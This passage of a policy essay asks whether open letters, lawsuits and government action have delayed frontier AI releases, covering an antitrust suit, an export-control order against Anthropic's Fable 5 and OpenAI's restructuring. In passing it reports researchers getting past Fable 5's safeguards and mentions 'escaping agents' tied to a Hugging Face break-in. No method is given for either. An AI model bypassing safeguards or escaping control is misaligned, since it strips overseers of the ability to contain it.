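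Sacks objected to the companies' request for a waiver from antitrust law, which he said they wanted "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed their request for an official approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue a company for harm done by its products. He thought liability and market pressure already gave labs enough reason to be careful. He questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator, and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

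The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens with the cartel remark and goes on to discuss regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge deserves an answer, because Anthropic could survive an expensive approval process more easily than a small competitor could. Trump, however, wondered why the companies would ask for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sacks and Trump can't both be right about the industry as a whole, though the rules might hurt some labs and protect others.

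Sacks's dare was a reasonable test of sincerity. Three days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody had yet named a future model that would be delayed. But the dare didn't address the labs' stated reason for wanting help, which was that any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. To agree among themselves not to build something, the labs might also need the waiver Sacks opposed.

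Anthropic did slow down by itself eleven weeks later, when it postponed training its next model. This was close to what Sacks had dared it to do, but Amodei gave other reasons, and there is little reason to think the dare caused the delay.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through their leaders' statements on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

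According to Huamani, the plaintiffs also cite the July employee letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They quote its remark about the competitive pressure that stops any lab from slowing down alone. The employees meant this as a reason for governments to act, but the plaintiffs use it as evidence of collusion, even though they say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

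The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own. American antitrust law generally makes the same distinction, so they will have to show that the leaders reached an agreement and didn't just say similar things on the same day. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between companies controlled its safety. His warning fits awkwardly with the plaintiffs' complaint that subscribers will have to wait longer for better models.

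The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing, and by early December there was no widely reported ruling or formal answer. Before anyone sued, Amodei had asked the government in his essay for a narrow legal waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work. A waiver looked unlikely in any case. Senator Josh Hawley, who had asked about the pause letter in 2023, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

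The lawsuit has not visibly stopped any lab from slowing down. OpenAI paused training two days after the plaintiffs filed it, and Anthropic announced its postponement in November. Each company acted on its own, and the plaintiffs say they accept that kind of decision. The suit is more likely to discourage the labs from agreeing on joint limits. That would be a serious loss if Amodei is right that the industry needs such limits.

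Companies may also become warier of letters by their own staff. A lab's lawyers can now point to an open letter that became evidence against the company, and may advise senior employees not to sign the next one. Signatories could lower the legal risk by asking each lab to act alone, but the employees wrote their letter because they believed no lab could act alone.

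## How letters compare with government action and other causes of delay

In June 2026 the US government changed two labs' model releases, one by order and the other by request. No open letter has had such a direct effect. Labs have also held models back because of poor results, a shortage of chips or their own safety tests. Critics can fairly claim credit for only a small part of the recorded delay, and their best result came from writing to officials rather than to a lab.

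### The order against Anthropic

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Lobbying had reportedly reduced this period from 90 days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Compliance was voluntary, and the order ruled out mandatory licensing.

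A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted organisations defending their computer systems. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. The order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Lawfare calls this the first time such controls were enforced to limit access to an AI model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

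Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had passed the information to officials. Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did support giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

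On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days off the market. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

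The order therefore affected both the timing of a release and how Anthropic will prepare later ones. It is less clear whether the order made anyone safer, since Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Chatham House adds that restricting models just before release does not slow the underlying development.

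### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI was ready to launch three models under the name GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes this limit to a government request and says such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). Federal testers examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

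That day, Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The request therefore very probably delayed the open launch by 13 days, a better-supported figure than anyone has for a letter.

A White House official disputed that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing themselves. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both describe the result as licensing in practice.

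*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic withdrew it only after the government ordered it to. After that, OpenAI complied with a request alone, much as OSHA's press releases led factories they had not named to improve. People who sign open letters can also make requests, but they can't order a lab to comply if it refuses.

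### What has held models back since 2019

The table groups 14 cases by their main stated cause. It leaves out the training pauses of 2026, most of which followed accidents, and delays to single features such as ChatGPT's adult mode. Two entries come from newspapers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported Meta's trouble with its largest Llama 4 model, and the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. Another comes from court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's legal structure.

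| Main cause | Lab and model | Length | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak performance | Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | Months | Too little improvement | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Infrastructure | OpenAI, GPT-4.5, 2025 | About a week for $20 subscribers | Shortage of chips | Altman |
| Infrastructure | DeepSeek, R2, 2025 | At least three months | Failed training on Huawei chips | *Financial Times* |
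| Lab's safety work | OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Nearly nine months for the full version | Fear of misuse | OpenAI |
| Lab's safety work | OpenAI, GPT-4, 2022–23 | More than six months after training | Testing | Altman's Senate testimony |
| Lab's safety work | OpenAI, open-weight model, 2025 | About three weeks | Extra safety tests | Altman |
| Lab's safety work | Anthropic, first Mythos model, April 2026 | About two months until Fable 5 | Hacking ability | Chatham House |
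| Lab's safety work | OpenAI, two unnamed models, by May 2026 | Not disclosed | Request by its safety committee | Not For Private Gain |
| Accident | OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Not disclosed | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI |
| Government | OpenAI, ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About four weeks | Privacy order | Italy's data protection authority |
| Government | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 for the first Mythos 5 users to return | Export controls | Anthropic |
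| Government | OpenAI, GPT-5.6, June 2026 | 13 days | Government request | OpenAI |
| Public pressure | Meta, Galactica, 2022 | Public demo withdrawn after about three days | Feedback from users | Meta |
| Public pressure | OpenAI, GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Withdrawn after about four days | Too much flattery | OpenAI |

In both public-pressure cases, people complained about a fault they could see for themselves. For example, Galactica, a model for scientific writing, produced confident nonsense. The complaints came after release, and neither was an open letter. None of the 14 cases has a letter as its main stated cause.

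Letters may still have influenced some of them. A lab gains credit by saying it needs more safety tests, but looks weak if it admits that its model is disappointing or that critics frightened it. The reasons for Meta's and DeepSeek's delays came from journalists rather than the labs. The table probably includes too many safety delays and too few caused by poor results or bad publicity.

A stated reason for a delay may be incomplete. In the GPT-5.6 announcement, OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request, but also gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. Altman's remark about the planned open launch suggests that the request mattered more. The reason for the order against Anthropic is also disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports claims that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South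 Korean telecoms company, or that the order continued an older dispute over military use.

Many delays never become public, so counting announced delays understates how often they happen. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays "two times", and that its requests for more information had caused others. The public learned this only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI. Kolter did not give the reasons for the delays or say how long they lasted, so it is unclear whether public criticism contributed.

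### A letter to two attorneys general

The best case for letters also centres on Kolter's committee. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit controlled a business that raised money from investors. OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's control and convert the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may balance a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit would have received shares and worked on charitable projects.

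In a letter dated 17 April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to demand answers from OpenAI and stop the change. More than 30 experts signed, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). The pause letter had about a thousand times as many signatures, but these signatories wrote to officials who could legally enforce the nonprofit's duty to the public. They also made a precise argument: OpenAI's founding documents put the benefit of humanity above private gain, so giving up control would break the charity's own rules.

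On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to the campaign's Not For Private Gain (2025) update. This closely matched the request and came only 18 days after the date on the letter. However, the attorneys general were already examining the plan, Musk was suing to stop it, and a group of charities and labour leaders had sent California a separate petition on 9 April. OpenAI did not concede the argument either, and ten days after the announcement its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

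The attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead in October, after securing 20 concessions. Three of the promises in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bear directly on releases:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions.
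- The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

In a calculation like Northlight's, OpenAI's directors are no longer allowed to count shareholders' lost revenue against a delay for safety. They could still argue that falling behind would harm the mission, so the rule doesn't remove competition from the decision. But it gives a cautious director a legal reason to ignore the argument that waiting is too expensive.

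The agreement mostly protected powers that already existed. It states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, which the committee has held since 2024. Kolter did not say when the two delays happened, so they may have come before the agreement or before the letter. The campaign probably helped keep the power to stop a release with the nonprofit, whose control OpenAI had planned to end. Officials can now object if OpenAI takes that power away, and California must receive advance notice of any material change to it.

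It is less clear how independently the committee uses its power. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony is some evidence against that, and he said the committee had met no resistance. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter was still the only director who did not sit on both boards. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about the escaping agents before the Hugging Face break-in.

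Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the October outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The campaigners have an interest in claiming a success and in showing that more work remains, but the signed agreement supports their claim of improvement. Their letter probably contributed to the improvement, along with the petition, the lawsuit and the officials' own review. No other open letter about AI has such a clear connection to a binding rule on releases.

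### Lawmakers who write letters, and bills in Congress

Officials sometimes write open letters too. In September 2026, around the time OpenAI unveiled Astra, the legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois called on the leading labs to agree on a slower pace. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* describes their proposed "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate together and outside experts would verify. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech led the call, and two other state senators signed it.

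Labs have more reason to listen to these five state legislators than to most signatories, since the five have passed laws before and could propose stricter ones. But they can't exempt companies from federal antitrust law, and later that month subscribers sued the labs over this kind of agreement, a jointly negotiated limit on speed. The labs' leaders endorsed a slower pace that month, though they had other reasons to. By early December, they had not announced a verified agreement like the one the lawmakers wanted.

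The July employee letter was sent to Washington for a related reason. According to experts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), labs wanted government-backed guidance that could bind every company at once and make a slowdown verifiable. The government's actions in June had been much less predictable. Its framework for testing new models was still unpublished in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

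Congress could replace these private arrangements with a public process. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main effect on releases |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
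| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a lab releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside labs and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Schiff's bill would affect release dates most directly. The SAFE AI Act could apply earlier, during training, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Only one Republican has backed the draft, and the president opposes a slowdown, so its prospects look poor for now.

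These bills are weakly linked to earlier letters, since Trahan cited the "right to warn" letter in 2024. But she had many other reasons to write a bill two years later, including the Hugging Face break-in.

### Pressure on labs or pressure for rules

Public opinion is on the critics' side. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

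The labs seem to lose few customers over these views. Demand for Astra exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity in the same month as the Quinnipiac poll, so many people evidently worry about AI and still pay for it. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because one customer who cancels will not slow the industry down, but a law might. However, people give up nothing by answering a survey, and none of these figures shows how many would base their vote on the issue.

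Direct pressure has worked best on small things, such as missing reports and single features. Governments have a much stronger record of delaying the release of whole models. They caused three of the delays in the table, and the length of each delay and the official action behind it are public.

Public pressure does not deserve credit for those three delays. The order against Anthropic began with a private report from Amazon, and Italy's regulator was enforcing privacy law. The two-month-old Mythos controversy had made American officials nervous about hacking, but no open letter had demanded that they withdraw Fable 5. Amazon's warning to the right officials led to a model's withdrawal within days, while the pause letter, despite its many signatories, did not get any lab to announce a pause.

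Pressure probably affects release dates more by leading to rules than by harming labs directly. The main evidence is the OpenAI restructuring, a single case in which the officials already had authority over the company. Most letter writers have no such official to approach, because no American law yet requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model. If Congress passed a law like the MONITOR Act, critics of a particular model could send their evidence to a regulator before the launch, and the regulator would have to decide whether it was strong enough to justify stopping the release.
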